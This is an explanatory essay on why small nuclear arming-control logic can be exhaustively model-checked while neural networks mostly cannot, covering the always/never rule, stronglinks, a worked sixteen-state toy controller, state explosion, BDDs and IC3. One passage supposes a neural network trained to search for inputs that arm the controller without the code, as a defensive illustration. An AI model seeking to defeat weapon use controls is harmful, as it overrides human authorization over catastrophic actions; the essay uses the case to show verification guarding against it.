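# Why nuclear use-control logic can be verified exhaustively and neural networks mostly cannot: finite states and complete specifications

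## Use control and the two conditions for exhaustive checking

Use control is the part of a nuclear weapon system that lets the weapon work when the proper authority orders its use and stops it from working otherwise. It includes guards, procedures, hardware, and logic, which is a circuit or program that takes in codes and sensor signals and determines whether the weapon may arm. If the logic is small enough, a computer can check every situation it can ever get into and prove that it never gives the arming signal when it shouldn't. This is a form of formal verification, the use of mathematical proof to show what a system will do. Nobody can do the same for most neural networks, the learned programs behind image recognition and chatbots. Two conditions account for most of the difference, and arming logic can meet both.

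### The always/never requirement

People who work on American nuclear weapons speak of the "always/never rule". *Nuclear Surety*, a chapter of the Department of Defense's public handbook, says that under this rule a weapon must always detonate on its intended target when the President authorizes it, and must never detonate in any other environment or for any other reason.

The two halves conflict. A weapon that cannot detonate satisfies "never" but is useless, and each lock that engineers add to ensure "never" is another part that can fail and leave the weapon a dud. In *One in a Million, Given the Accident*, Weaver gives an example from Sandia National Laboratories, which engineers the non-nuclear parts of the weapons and where he works. In the late 1950s, Sandia's engineers wanted switches on missile warheads that would close only in flight. The Army objected that an additional switch would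 reduce reliability.

The "never" half of the rule has to hold against both accidents and people. The Department of Energy's *Security and Use Control of Nuclear Explosives and Nuclear Weapons* (2026) defines two ways people can break the rule, one for each half. Deliberate unauthorized use covers stealing a nuclear explosive and malevolently detonating one without authority from national command. Denial of authorized use is any unauthorized act that would keep the weapon from working when it should.

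For accidents, the government expresses "never" as a limit on probability. The Department of Energy's *Nuclear Explosive and Weapon Surety Program* (2026) sets the current limits, which date back to a 1968 standard. Before a weapon receives its enabling inputs, the probability of a premature nuclear detonation must not exceed one in a billion over the weapon's lifetime in normal conditions, and one in a million for each credible accident. The same order states that "prevent" implies an absolute assurance that nobody can guarantee. "Never" therefore means a very low probability in hardware, but it can keep its literal meaning in logic, which can be treated as a mathematical object.

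### Authorization, trajectory and arming

In the first American weapons, the crew kept the nuclear material separate from the rest of the weapon until shortly before use, which made an accidental nuclear explosion very unlikely. From the late 1950s, designers sealed the material inside and relied on switches to prevent such an accident. Weaver describes two kinds of switch. The "ready/safe" switch was turned by a small motor when the motor received an ordinary voltage from the aircraft. Environmental sensing devices, typically accelerometers or barometers, closed at the right acceleration or altitude.

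Both were vulnerable to accidents that imitated the signal they responded to. A short circuit can supply a voltage, and a bomb that falls from a disintegrating aircraft falls much like one dropped on purpose. On January 24, 1961, a B-52 broke apart over Goldsboro, North Carolina, with two bombs aboard. One came down by parachute with little damage. The breakup and the fall had damaged or activated three of its four safety mechanisms. The fourth, a ready/safe switch still set to "safe", kept the firing signal from reaching the explosives.

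The architecture that followed encloses the parts needed for detonation in a barrier against stray electrical energy and leaves a gateway for the proper signal. The gateway is a *stronglink*, a switch that opens only when it receives a particular pattern of long and short electrical pulses, called its unique signal. Any other pattern makes the switch lock in its safe position. Analysts compare the unique signal with naturally occurring signals to check that lightning or static electricity will not reproduce it by chance.

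According to the handbook, modern requirements call for two independent stronglinks in each firing set. One responds to a signal of human intent, which a person must enter and the weapon may not store. The other relies on *trajectory sensing*, in which a subsystem inside the weapon senses whether the warhead is going through the motions and environments particular to its delivery system. For a ballistic missile, that means rising through the atmosphere, leaving it and re-entering. This subsystem often stores the signal pattern for the second stronglink.

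A *permissive action link*, or PAL, is a device in or attached to the weapon system that prevents arming or launching until someone inserts a prescribed code or combination. The handbook files PALs under use control and stronglinks under safety. Stronglink designers have to guard against the pattern arising by chance, while PAL designers have to guard against a person who has the weapon and wants to set it off. Crews of land-based and submarine-based missiles also need a code from outside before they can launch, and bomber crews need one to use their weapons. Not every weapon has every use-control feature.

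Apart from the hardware, the public description is a short rule. The weapon may arm only if the right code has arrived, a person has signalled intent, and the flight resembles the one the designers expected. To apply the rule, the logic needs memory to record whether the code has arrived and whether a wrong pattern has locked the switch.

### States, inputs and properties

In *Dishwashers of Armageddon*, a set of slides from Sandia, Armstrong, Evans and colleagues (2019) compare the controllers they work on to a dishwasher. The comparison is also useful for explaining the vocabulary.

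Suppose a dishwasher's controller remembers whether the door is open or closed, which of five phases the machine is in (idle, filling, washing, draining, drying), and whether the heater is on. A *state* is the values of everything the system remembers at one moment, so this controller has 2 × 5 × 2 = 20 states. An *input* is something that reaches the system from outside. This controller has four inputs: the door opens, the door closes, someone presses start, and the timer runs out. A *finite-state machine* is a system with a limited number of states and a fixed rule that gives the next state for each combination of state and input. The dishwasher's whole behavior therefore fits in a table of 20 × 4 = 80 entries. A state is *reachable* if some sequence of inputs leads to it from the start. Some of the 20 states may be unreachable, as "washing, door open" is in a sound design.

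A *specification* is a precise written statement of required behavior, in terms of signals that the system can observe or produce. "The machine is never in the washing phase while the door is open" is a specification, because anyone can look at a state and tell whether it complies. "The machine should be safe around children" is not, because it doesn't define which states are safe.

That sentence is also a *safety property*, a requirement that something bad never happens. If the machine breaks it, it does so at a definite moment, and a finite record of events up to that moment proves the violation. A *liveness property* requires that something good eventually happens, for instance that a machine started with its door closed eventually finishes. No finite record can refute this, because the machine might still finish later. Adding a deadline turns the requirement into a safety property. If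 the machine must finish within three hours, a cycle still running one second after the third hour has broken the requirement.

The "never" half of the weapon rule is plainly a safety property. The "always" half looks like a liveness property, but the Department of Energy's *Protection of Use Control Vulnerabilities and Designs* (2026) defines use control in terms of "timely" authorized use, and once someone writes down how many seconds "timely" means, the "always" half becomes a safety property too. (The word "safety" does double duty here. To a weapons engineer it means protection against accidents. To a logician a safety property is any requirement of the "never" kind, and a requirement that a thief with a wrong code must not succeed counts as one.)

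### What testing leaves open

In their poster *Formal Verification of High-Consequence Controls*, Armstrong, Hulette and colleagues call the safety requirements of weapon controllers "always/never properties." They write that testing ensures function but, unlike formal methods, cannot ensure the absence of failure.

Showing through testing that a physical part rarely fails takes many trials. Brewer (2018), in *Modern U.S. Nuclear Weapon System Safety Design Process*, reports that it takes about 700 tests without a failure to show, with only 50% confidence, that one safety subsystem fails no more than once in a thousand times. A part with a failure rate of one in a thousand survives *n* trials in a row with probability 0.999ⁿ, which drops to one half at *n* ≈ 693. Reaching 95% confidence would take about 3,000 tests. Showing a failure rate of one in a million directly, even at 50% confidence,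 would take nearly 700,000. Brewer's 700 tests also cover only one subset of conditions, and a fire, a crash and a lightning strike are all different conditions.

Sandia therefore "asserts" the numbers, in Brewer's word, rather than claiming to prove them by test. It bases them on design from first principles, limited testing, quality control and expert judgment. The assertion relies on several subsystems, each with a one-in-a-thousand chance of failing. If the subsystems fail independently, the chance of two failing together is one in a million, and the chance of three failing together is one in a billion. Weaver notes that independence is harder to achieve as the design becomes more complex.

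Logic fails in another way, because a wrong entry in the dishwasher's table produces the wrong action every time the machine meets that state and that input, and at no other time. A thousand successful tests that miss the combination are therefore no evidence about it. Trying every input sequence is impractical even for a dishwasher. With four possible inputs, there are 4²⁰, or about 1.1 trillion, sequences of twenty inputs, and testing one per second would take some 35,000 years. But the table has only 80 entries, and what the machine does next depends only on its present state and the next input. Checking the entries for all reachable states therefore covers every sequence of every length.

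### The two conditions

The first condition for the argument above is that a person or program can check every reachable state. Twenty states are easy to check, but each additional yes-or-no value that a system remembers doubles the number of possible states. A continuous quantity, such as temperature, has no finite list of values to check unless somebody divides it into ranges.

The second condition is that the requirement is written precisely enough to check. A program that visits every state needs to know which ones are bad. "Never arm unless authorized" does not yet tell it, because authorization is a decision by the President and no circuit can observe that. What the circuit observes is a code. So the engineers have to restate the rule in signals, along the lines of: the arming output is never on unless the correct code has arrived since the last reset. Now the check is possible, and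 it settles exactly what the sentence says. A spy who has stolen the code satisfies the sentence. Guarding the code, vetting the people who handle it and requiring two of them to be present are tasks for other parts of the system, and the proof is silent about them. (Whether a specification also leaves no case open, which is what makes it complete, is a further demand.)

When both conditions are met, exhaustive checking gives a result about the logic as designed. That result holds for the hardware only if the hardware behaves as designed, and in a fire it may not. Around 1970, Sandia's safety engineers filled what they called a "burned board room" with circuit boards, wires and switches that had melted, shorted or closed in ways nobody had predicted, and showed it to visiting officials. Barriers and stronglinks are there partly so that safety does not depend on how damaged circuits behave.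 Weaklinks serve the same purpose. They are parts essential to detonation that fail early in an accident and leave the weapon inoperable.

### "Like a dishwasher"

Sandia's description of its weapon controllers bears on both conditions. Armstrong and colleagues write on their slides that their control systems are "mostly low complexity, relatively easy to analyze, like a dishwasher". But the systems often have many complex requirements for safety, security and reliability, and breaking one has severe consequences. In their view, this combination makes the controllers an ideal case for formal methods. They design such controllers as statecharts, diagrams of states and the transitions between them, which their verification tools can analyze. According to the poster, too, the requirements are stricter than is typical elsewhere, while the devices are in many cases simpler.

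This is encouraging on the first condition. The second is less simple than the phrase "never arm unless authorized" suggests, since a controller with one output and a few dozen states may still have to obey a long list of rules, and somebody has to write each of them down correctly. The description also comes from the people who build the tools, on slides meant to justify building them. It gives no count of states or requirements, and "mostly" admits exceptions. It also may not stay true as weapons are modernized. The Department of Defense explains in its release *DOD Reissues Nuclear Weapons Systems Surety Program Standards* that modernized weapon systems rely increasingly on digital technologies and that this may introduce new vulnerabilities. Digital parts make it easy to add functions, each of which adds states.

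Outsiders cannot settle the matter by inspection, because the Department of Energy restricts most of the information they would want to see under two categories of weapon data. Sigma 14 covers how someone could use a weapon without authority or keep it from working, and Sigma 15 covers the design and function of use-control systems. The department notes that not all use-control design information is Sigma 15, and the definitions, the numerical limits and the general scheme of stronglinks and codes are public. But the detailed use-control requirements for new and refurbished weapons are in a classified attachment to the surety order. The public record therefore lacks both documents that an exhaustive check compares, the state machine and its specification. Published research can show that the method works on controllers of the kind Sandia describes, and Sandia's unclassified reports can describe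 how its engineers used it, but an outsider who wants to follow a complete check has to invent a controller.

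## Theory: checking every reachable state of a small arming controller

### A controller with sixteen states

The following controller is hypothetical and does not model a real weapon. It keeps three elements of the public scheme: a secret code, a signal that the flight looks right, and a lock against wrong guesses. The code is only two symbols, A then B, which would be far too weak in practice but lets a reader check everything by hand.

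The controller stores three values. Code progress, *p*, is 0 before any symbol has arrived, 1 after a correct first symbol, 2 after the full code, and L once a wrong symbol has locked the controller. The environment latch, *e*, is a one-bit memory that changes from 0 to 1 when the sensors report the expected flight and keeps that value after the signal ends. The arming output, *a*, is 1 while the controller sends the arming signal. Together, these values give 4 × 2 × 2 = 16 possible states. Each state is written (*p*, *e*, *a*), so (2,1,0) means that the full code has arrived and the sensors have reported the expected flight, but nobody has yet sent the command to arm. The controller starts in (0,0,0).

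Five inputs can reach it:

| Input | Effect |
|---|---|
| A | If *p* = 0, *p* becomes 1. If *p* = 1, *p* becomes L. Otherwise nothing changes. |
| B | If *p* = 1, *p* becomes 2. If *p* = 0, *p* becomes L. Otherwise nothing changes. |
| ENV | *e* becomes 1. |
| ARM | If *p* = 2 and *e* = 1, *a* becomes 1. Otherwise nothing changes. |
| RESET | If *p* = L, nothing changes. Otherwise *p*, *e* and *a* all become 0. |

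Symbols that arrive after the full code have no effect, and a locked controller never unlocks. The full table of rules has 16 × 5 = 80 entries, as many as the dishwasher's. The requirement is that if *a* = 1, then *p* = 2 and *e* = 1.

### What counts as a violation

Even this controller can run for any length of time, and it has infinitely many possible runs. A check that something never happens has to cover all of them, so it needs an exact definition of a violation. *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs* (Lamport, 1977) introduced the terms "safety" and "liveness" for programs. By Lamport's later account, his definitions were informal, and the rigorous ones came afterwards.

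The usual definition of safety comes from Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*. They treat an execution as an infinite sequence of states, σ = s₀s₁s₂…, and if the system stops they repeat its last state forever. A property P is a set of such sequences, the acceptable ones. A system has the property if every execution it can produce belongs to the set. Write σᵢ for the first *i* states of σ. Then P is a safety property if the following holds:

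> For every execution σ outside P, there is some *i* such that σᵢβ is outside P for every infinite sequence of states β.

An unacceptable execution goes wrong after some finite number of steps, and no continuation β can repair it. *Model Checking of Safety Properties* (1999) calls a beginning that cannot be repaired a *bad prefix*. For the arming controller, a bad prefix is any sequence of states in which the output comes on without the code or without the right flight. A later RESET may turn the output off, but the execution still violates the requirement that this never happen.

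P is a liveness property if every finite sequence of states has some continuation in P, so that there are no bad prefixes. Alpern and Schneider proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. Their proof uses topology, but a direct argument is short. Given a property P, let N (for "never") be the set of executions that contain no bad prefix for P, and let E (for "eventually") be the set of executions that are in P or outside N. An execution in both N and E must be in P, and every execution in P is in both. N is a safety property by construction. E is a liveness property because every finite sequence of states has a continuation in E. If the sequence has a continuation in P, that continuation is also in E. If it has none, it is a bad prefix, so all its continuations are outside N and therefore in E.

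The safety and liveness parts need different kinds of proof. According to Alpern and Schneider, a safety proof uses an invariance argument, which shows that something true at the start stays true. A liveness proof shows that some quantity that cannot decrease forever keeps decreasing until the good thing happens.

The requirement on the arming controller is the simplest kind of safety property, because we can check it one state at a time. Katoen (2007), in *Safety and Liveness Properties*, defines such a property, called an *invariant*, as a single condition that must be true at every moment of every execution. A system has the invariant exactly when the condition is true in every reachable state. So instead of examining infinitely many endless executions, we can check a list of states, which is finite for a finite machine.

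### Making the list

In the early 1980s two pairs of researchers independently proposed having a computer check a finite system by going through its states, instead of having a person construct a proof. Clarke and Emerson (1982) published the idea in *Design and synthesis of synchronization skeletons using branching time temporal logic*, and Queille and Sifakis (1982) in *Specification and verification of concurrent systems in CESAR*. Their method, model checking, determines whether a finite graph of states satisfies a formula in temporal logic, a notation for statements such as "always" and "eventually". In their Turing Award lecture, *Model Checking*, Clarke, Emerson and Sifakis (2009) recall that the early reaction was mostly confusion and disinterest, and that many people felt the method could not work well in practice.

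For an invariant the method comes down to searching a graph. The version that Tripakis (2019), in *Formal Verification*, gives under the name breadth-first search goes as follows:

1. Put the start state in a queue.
2. Take the state at the head of the queue, check it against the requirement, and mark it as explored.
3. Work out where each possible input leads from that state. Add any state not seen before to the end of the queue.
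4. Go back to step 2 until the queue is empty.

On the arming controller the search proceeds in rounds, one for each additional input:

| Fewest inputs needed | New states (*p*, *e*, *a*) | Total so far |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0,0,0) | 1 |
| 1 | (1,0,0), (L,0,0), (0,1,0) | 4 |
| 2 | (2,0,0), (1,1,0), (L,1,0) | 7 |
| 3 | (2,1,0) | 8 |
| 4 | (2,1,1) | 9 |
| 5 | none | 9 |

From (2,1,1), the inputs A, B, ENV and ARM leave the state unchanged and RESET returns the controller to the start, so the queue is now empty. The search found nine reachable states. The controller is armed in only one of them, (2,1,1), where the code has arrived and the flight looks right, so the requirement holds. Proving this took 45 checks, one for each of the five inputs in each of the nine states. The remaining seven states, all with *a* = 1, are unreachable.

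Tripakis points out that the temporal logic behind many model checkers applies only to infinite executions, so a machine that jams immediately after each violation would formally pass. He recommends checking first that no reachable state is a dead end, which the same search can do. The arming controller has no dead ends, since each of its 80 table entries gives a next state.

The cost of the search is proportional to the number of reachable states plus the number of transitions between them, because it visits each only once. Clarke, Emerson and Sistla, in *Automatic Verification of Finite-State Concurrent Systems Using Temporal Logic Specifications*, proved a similar bound in 1986 for every formula of their temporal logic: the time grows in proportion to the length of the formula multiplied by the size of the graph. Their program checked machines with several hundred states in a matter of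 seconds. By the time of the Turing lecture, plain enumeration could cope with about a million states. (The difficulty is that the number of states can grow exponentially with the number of parts in a system.)

### Why the search stops, and why length does not matter

Every round except the last adds at least one state to the list, and only 16 states exist, so the search stops after at most 16 rounds, whatever the rules in the table are. This argument fails for a machine with infinitely many states. If the controller also counted its inputs without limit, every input would produce a new state, and the search would go on forever without finding anything wrong.

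Although the search looked at sequences of no more than five inputs, it can rule out a violation even after five million. The proof is by induction on the number of inputs. After zero inputs the controller is in its start state, which is on the list. Suppose that after *k* inputs the controller is always in a listed state. The search has already followed all five possible inputs from every listed state, and each led to a state on the list. So the controller is also in a listed state after *k* + 1 inputs, and therefore after any number. This covers infinite executions too, because any execution that violates a safety property does so after finitely many inputs.

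If the controller can reach a bad state at all, it can do so in at most 15 inputs. Suppose a sequence of a million inputs ends in a bad state. The controller has only 16 states, so it must visit some of them repeatedly. Removing the inputs between two visits to the same state leaves a sequence that still ends in the bad state, because how the controller responds to an input depends only on its current state. Doing this until no state repeats leaves at most 15 inputs. More generally, Clarke and colleagues state that if a violation exists, one exists within the diameter of the graph, which is the longest of all the shortest paths between two states.

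The search also raises no false alarms about the machine as described. It lists a state only when some sequence of inputs leads there from the start, so any bad state it reports comes with a way to reach it.

### The same result by induction

One could also have proved the requirement without listing any states. Lamport shows how, generalizing a method that Robert Floyd published ten years earlier for programs that run one step at a time. A statement is always true if it is true in the start state and every step from any state where it is true leaves it true. A statement that meets both conditions is an *inductive invariant*.

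We use induction to check the statement "if *a* = 1, then *p* = 2 and *e* = 1". It is true at the start because *a* = 0. Next, we assume it is true in some state and check whether it stays true after each input.

- A or B arrives. If *a* = 1, then by assumption *p* = 2, and the controller ignores symbols after the full code. If *a* = 0, it stays 0.
- ENV arrives. It can only change *e* to 1, which cannot make the statement false.
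- ARM arrives. It turns the output on only when *p* = 2 and *e* = 1.
- RESET arrives. Either it sets *a* to 0, or the controller is locked and nothing changes.

The statement is true after each of them, so it is true forever. This proof took a few lines where the search took 45 steps, but somebody had to think of it. "The controller is never both locked and armed" is also true in all nine reachable states, but the same kind of induction cannot prove it. The statement is true in the state (1,0,1), where the controller is armed with half a code entered, because the controller is not locked. The input A is a wrong symbol in that state, so it locks the controller while the output stays on, and the statement becomes false. The controller can never reach (1,0,1), but the statement does not exclude that state, so the proof has to cover it. The solution is to prove a stronger statement that implies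 this one, such as the original requirement.

Lamport's example has the same difficulty. One process puts messages into a buffer with limited room, another takes them out, and he wants to show that the number of messages never falls below zero or exceeds the capacity. To prove this, he attaches stronger statements to each point in the two programs, relating the number of messages to the counters that the processes read before they act. Clarke and colleagues write that constructing such proofs by hand is tedious, difficult and dependent on human ingenuity.

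The set of reachable states that the search produces can also serve as the invariant in an inductive proof. According to slides from TU Graz (2020), it is the smallest invariant that could serve, and the largest is the set of all states from which no sequence of inputs leads to a violation. The proof can also use any set between these two that the inputs cannot lead out of. In the arming controller, the smallest and largest invariants are the same nine states, so the requirement happened to be exactly the statement that the induction needed. In larger systems the two sets usually differ, and a short statement describing a set between them can replace a very long list of states.

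### A reset that forgets the output

Suppose the engineers made a mistake, so that RESET clears *p* and *e* but leaves *a* unchanged. This could easily happen if someone added the arming output late in the design and didn't update the reset rule.

The search runs as before through its first nine states. From the ninth, (2,1,1), RESET leads to (0,0,1), which is armed with no code and no flight. To trace the error, a program only has to record, for each new state, the earlier state and input that first led to it. Following these records back to the start gives the counterexample A, B, ENV, ARM, RESET. No shorter sequence exposes the error, because the search finds every state reachable in four inputs before any that needs five.

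Few other sequences of five inputs expose the error. The controller can arm after four inputs only if the first three are A, B and ENV, with A before B, and the fourth is ARM. Three orders meet those conditions, and the fifth input must then be RESET. So three of the 5⁵ = 3,125 possible sequences of five inputs expose the error. A tester who tried random sequences of five, starting afresh each time, would need about 720 of them for an even chance of exposing it, and about 3,100 for a 95% chance. Longer sequences would be more likely to expose it, and a tester who thought of resetting an armed controller would find it at once, but the exhaustive search finds it without anyone having to think of that test.

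The search can also run backwards, which is close to how the original model checkers computed "some path leads to a bad state". It starts with the set of bad states, adds every state from which one input leads into the set, and repeats until nothing changes. In the correct controller, the set begins with the seven bad states and never grows, since no good state leads to a bad one. With the faulty reset, it grows from 7 to 8, 9, 11, 13 and finally 14 states. The start state joins in the fifth round, so the shortest counterexample is again five inputs long. The two states left outside the set, in which the controller is permanently locked and unarmed, are the only ones from which no sequence of inputs leads to a bad state.

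Engineers value a model checker's counterexamples as much as its answer about whether a requirement holds. In his part of the Turing lecture, Clarke writes that it is impossible to overestimate the importance of counterexamples, and that some people use model checking just to get them. The first model checker did not produce counterexamples to requirements that something never happen. Michael Browne added them to a successor in 1984.

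### A code that is too short

A different mistake is more troubling. Suppose RESET works properly, but in the start state the input B, which should lock the controller, sets *p* to 2. Half the code then has the same effect as the full code.

The search finds no violation. It visits the same nine states as before but finishes one round sooner, and the only armed state has *p* = 2 and *e* = 1, as required. The induction also works unchanged. Yet the input sequence B, ENV, ARM arms the weapon without anyone having entered the code.

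Both methods checked the requirement correctly, but it was the wrong requirement. It treated "*p* = 2" as meaning that the code had arrived, but *p* is the controller's own record, which the controller keeps incorrectly. A note on *Specifying Concurrent Program Modules* describes the general problem with the early methods, which proved that a program had certain properties, though the program could still be incorrect because it lacked others.

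We can fix the requirement by defining "authorized" in terms of the inputs the controller has received. The requirement then depends on past inputs, so it can't be checked from the controller's current state alone. A second small machine, the monitor, can keep the necessary history. It receives the same inputs as the controller but never reads *p*, *e* or *a*. It records whether the code symbols since the last RESET (or since the start) are none yet, A alone, a sequence beginning with A then B, or anything else. It also records whether ENV has arrived since the last RESET. The requirement is now that whenever *a* = 1, the code symbols since the last RESET began with A then B, and ENV has arrived since that RESET.

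This is again a condition on single states, provided each state includes both the controller's state and the monitor's. *Model Checking Regular Safety Properties* (Katoen, 2007) presents the general result that whenever a finite machine can recognize the bad prefixes of a safety property, checking the property reduces to checking an invariant of the system combined with that machine. The same search therefore works, but over a longer list of states.

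The monitor has 4 × 2 = 8 states and the controller has 16, so there are 16 × 8 = 128 combinations. With the correct controller, the search reaches 19 of them. In seven, the controller is unlocked and its record matches the monitor's. In the other twelve, the controller is locked and the two records can differ, because RESET clears the monitor but has no effect on a locked controller. The output is off in all twelve. It is on in only one reachable combination, where it should be on, so the correct controller passes after the search checks 95 state-input pairs.

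The design with the short code fails after three inputs. After B, ENV and ARM, the output is on, but the monitor has recorded a sequence that begins with B. The design with the faulty reset also fails, after the same five inputs as before, because the monitor clears its record when RESET arrives but the output stays on.

The monitor is only as good as the person who writes it. An engineer who wrongly believed that the code was B alone would put the same belief into the controller and the monitor, and the search would find them in perfect agreement. It helps if different people write the two. It also helps that the monitor describes only when arming is permitted and leaves out how the controller works, so it tends to be shorter and easier to read than a full design. (Even a correct monitor leaves other requirements open: a controller that never arms would pass this one.)

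### Longer codes

A real code would have many more symbols. If the code has *n* symbols, each A or B, and the other rules are unchanged, code progress can be L or any whole number from 0 to *n*, which makes *n* + 2 values. With the output off, each value can occur with the environment latch at 0 or 1, which gives 2(*n* + 2) reachable states. The output is on in only one reachable state, where the full code has arrived and the latch is set. The total is 2*n* + 5, which for *n* = 2 gives the nine states already found.

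With a 64-symbol code, the controller has 133 reachable states and 665 state-input pairs. There are 2⁶⁴, or about 1.8 × 10¹⁹, possible strings of 64 symbols, and testing them all at a billion per second would take about 585 years.

The search avoids this because it works from the design, which includes the code, instead of guessing. From any state there are only two symbols to try, and the table shows which one is right. All the wrong strings end in the locked state, so the search deals with them together. Because the search already has the code, its result is no evidence that the code is hard to guess. A separate calculation puts the chance of success at one in 2⁶⁴ for somebody with a single weapon, a lock that closes permanently at the first wrong symbol, and no information about the code.

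The controller has few states because it records its position in the code but not the symbols entered. If it instead stored every symbol and compared the whole string with the code at the end, a person at the keypad would notice almost no difference except in when it locks. But its memory could then hold any of about 3.7 × 10¹⁹ strings of up to 64 symbols, giving it too many states for any computer to list one at a time. Letting officials change the code would have a similar effect, because the stored code would become part of the state. How easy a controller is to check therefore depends partly on its design.

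None of this affects the inductive proof. With "*p* = *n*" in place of "*p* = 2", the argument for each input is the same, whatever *n* is and whichever symbols make up the code. One short proof therefore covers an infinite family of machines, with codes of every length, whereas a search has to start over for each *n*. Lamport explicitly does not assume that a program's variables have finitely many possible values, and his proof about the buffer holds for a buffer of any size.

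### Who or what sends the inputs

Neither the search nor the induction depends on where the inputs come from. The search follows all five inputs at each state, including those no sensible operator would send, and the inductive step assumes only that the next input is one of the five. Lamport's definition of a program allows the same freedom, since the choice of which process moves next is arbitrary at every step and a single step may have several possible outcomes.

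The result therefore holds for a trained crew, a child pressing buttons, and a thief with the complete circuit diagram and years to experiment. It also holds for a neural network, even if the network was trained on millions of simulated attempts to arm the controller without the code and is better than any person at searching for a sequence of inputs that would do so. At each step the network can only send one of five inputs to a controller in one of nine states. The search has already checked every such combination, so the result holds without anyone having to understand the network or predict what it will do.

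Successful tests are evidence about inputs like those the testers tried. A neural network that replaces the crew may send different kinds of inputs, so part of that evidence loses its value. The exhaustive result does not depend on which inputs are likely, so it still holds after the change.

The check assumes that only the five inputs can affect the output. An attacker who opens the case and applies a voltage to the output wire bypasses those inputs, so the table doesn't cover that attack. The check also assumes that inputs arrive one at a time. If two could arrive at the same instant, the designers would have to specify what happens then, and the search would have to include it. Finally, the controller treats anyone who enters the correct code as authorized, including a spy who stole it or a neural network that obtained it.

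A neural network could generate the ENV signal without weakening the proof about the controller. If designers replaced a simple acceleration threshold with a network that takes in sensor readings and sends ENV when it recognizes the right trajectory, the controller would still never arm without both the code and ENV, however badly the network performed. The proof would not show that the network sends ENV only on the right flights. Showing that would require checking the network's behavior over streams of sensor readings, against a requirement that doesn't define "right".

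## Theory: how size and continuous quantities limit the check

The arming controller was easy to check partly because it had a finite list of states. A neural network running on a digital computer is also a finite-state machine, because the computer's memory is finite. Finiteness alone does not make a system checkable, since many finite systems have far too many states to search. Nor is it necessary, since some infinite systems can be verified with a proof of a few lines.

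### State explosion

A system that stores *n* bits can have 2ⁿ states, as Mayo notes in *Robust Digital Computation in the Physical World* (2017), a set of Sandia slides. Suppose engineers give the arming controller a 32-bit counter that counts inputs and returns to zero when it is full. The counter has about 4.3 billion values, and each of the controller's nine reachable states can occur with any of them, which makes 38.7 billion reachable states. A program that checks a million states per second would take almost 11 hours to check them all. Adding a second 32-bit counter that counts something unrelated would extend the search to about five million years.

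Computer scientists call this growth *state explosion*. It affects testing at least as badly. Armstrong, Punnoose and colleagues (2014) point out in *Survey of Existing Tools for Formal Verification* that exhaustively testing the division of two 64-bit numbers would take 2¹²⁸ tests, and that a few hundred bytes of memory can give a system too many states to cover by testing or simulation.

The search takes time proportional to the number of states and transitions, which can grow exponentially with the length of the design. The counter, for example, takes one line to describe and multiplies the number of states by 4.3 billion. Deciding whether a circuit with *n* bits of memory can reach a bad state is *PSPACE-complete*. "PSPACE" means that the problem can be solved with little working memory. To find out whether a route of at most 2ᵏ steps connects two states, a program can try every state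 as a midpoint and check each half of the route in the same way, reusing the same memory. For 600 bits of state, this takes only about a million bits of working memory but an impractical amount of time. "Complete" means that any problem solvable in a modest amount of memory can be rewritten as a problem of this kind. A fast method for all circuits would therefore also solve a huge class of other problems quickly, including most puzzles and code-breaking tasks. Almost nobody expects such a method to exist, although its impossibility remains unproven.

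These statements describe the worst case. In *Model Checking and the Curse of Dimensionality*, Clarke says that state explosion is unavoidable in the worst case, but that engineers can now verify systems with astronomical numbers of states. The counter shows how both can be true. It has no effect on arming, so an engineer can leave it out, which reduces the 38.7 billion states back to nine. Many model checkers do this automatically by deleting every variable that cannot influence the requirement.

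### Storing sets instead of states

The early model checkers kept a list or table that grew in proportion to the number of states. Burch, Clarke and colleagues (1992), in *Symbolic Model Checking*, replaced the list with formulas. Their subtitle promises "10²⁰ States and Beyond". (That many states fit into 67 bits of memory, which is less than nine bytes, so the number is less imposing than it looks.)

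A formula can describe a set of states without listing them. "The output is off, or the full code has arrived and the latch is set" describes the nine reachable states of the arming controller. Burch and colleagues represented such formulas as *binary decision diagrams*, which Randal Bryant had published in 1986. Such a diagram can be derived from a tree that tests the bits of a state in a fixed order and ends in "yes" or "no" for each combination. The controller has four bits, so its tree has 15 tests. Merging identical branches and deleting any test whose two outcomes lead to the same place turns the tree into the diagram. If the output bit is tested first, "off" leads straight to "yes", and the diagram needs only four tests.

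With the counter added, the full tree would have 2³⁶ endings. The diagram still needs only four tests to represent all 38.7 billion states, because none of the counter's bits affects the answer. A program never builds the full tree, since it can make the diagram directly by combining smaller ones with "and" or "or".

The search from the previous section then works on whole sets:

1. Make a diagram R for the set of start states.
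2. Make a second diagram for the rules. It covers the bits of the present state, the input and the next state, and it gives "yes" when that input takes the one state to the other.
3. Combine the two and eliminate the present state and the input, which leaves a diagram for every state one step away from R.
4. Add those states to R. If R has changed, go back to step 3.
5. Check whether R and the set of bad states overlap.

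In a fixed order of tests each set has exactly one diagram, so it is easy to tell whether R has changed.

One weakness of the method is that a compact diagram does not shorten a long path. If the counter stays in the model, the forward search needs over four billion rounds, because the counter goes up by one per input. The backward search still stops after one round, whatever the counter's value.

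The other weakness is that some sets have no small diagram. To test whether two 32-bit numbers are equal, a diagram that alternates between their bits needs about a hundred tests. A diagram that tests every bit of one number before starting on the other needs more than four billion, because it must distinguish all 2³² values of the first number. For the middle digits of a product of two numbers, the diagram grows exponentially with the length of the numbers, whatever order it tests the bits in.

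### SAT solvers and IC3

Some newer methods use *SAT solvers*, programs that take a formula in yes-or-no variables and either find values that make it true or prove that none exist. The problem is hard in the worst case, but solvers often succeed on formulas with millions of variables.

*Bounded model checking*, which dates from the late 1990s, turns the search for a counterexample into one such formula. Write *s*₀ for the start state and *s*₁, *s*₂ and so on for the states after each input. The formula for *k* inputs is:

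> *s*₀ is a start state, the rules allow each step from *s*₀ to *s*₁, *s*₁ to *s*₂, and so on up to *sₖ*, and at least one of these states is bad.

The formula's length depends on *k* and the size of the design, but not on the number of states. If the solver finds values that satisfy the formula, they give a counterexample. If no values do, the result covers only sequences of up to *k* inputs. It becomes a full proof once *k* reaches the greatest distance from the start to any reachable state. With the 32-bit counter in the model, that distance is in the billions.

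IC3, which Aaron Bradley published in 2011, avoids the long formula by building an inductive invariant piece by piece. It maintains a series of formulas F₀, F₁, …, Fₖ. F₀ describes the start state, and each Fᵢ includes every state reachable in at most *i* inputs, though it may also include unreachable ones. The algorithm repeats these steps:

1. Use the SAT solver to find a state in Fₖ from which one input leads to a violation.
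2. If there is such a state, check whether any state in the formula before leads to it, and if so, trace that state back in the same way. A trail that arrives at the start state is a counterexample.
3. If nothing in the earlier formula leads to the troublesome state, exclude it. Before doing so, drop every detail of the state that the argument does not need, so that one exclusion removes many states at once.
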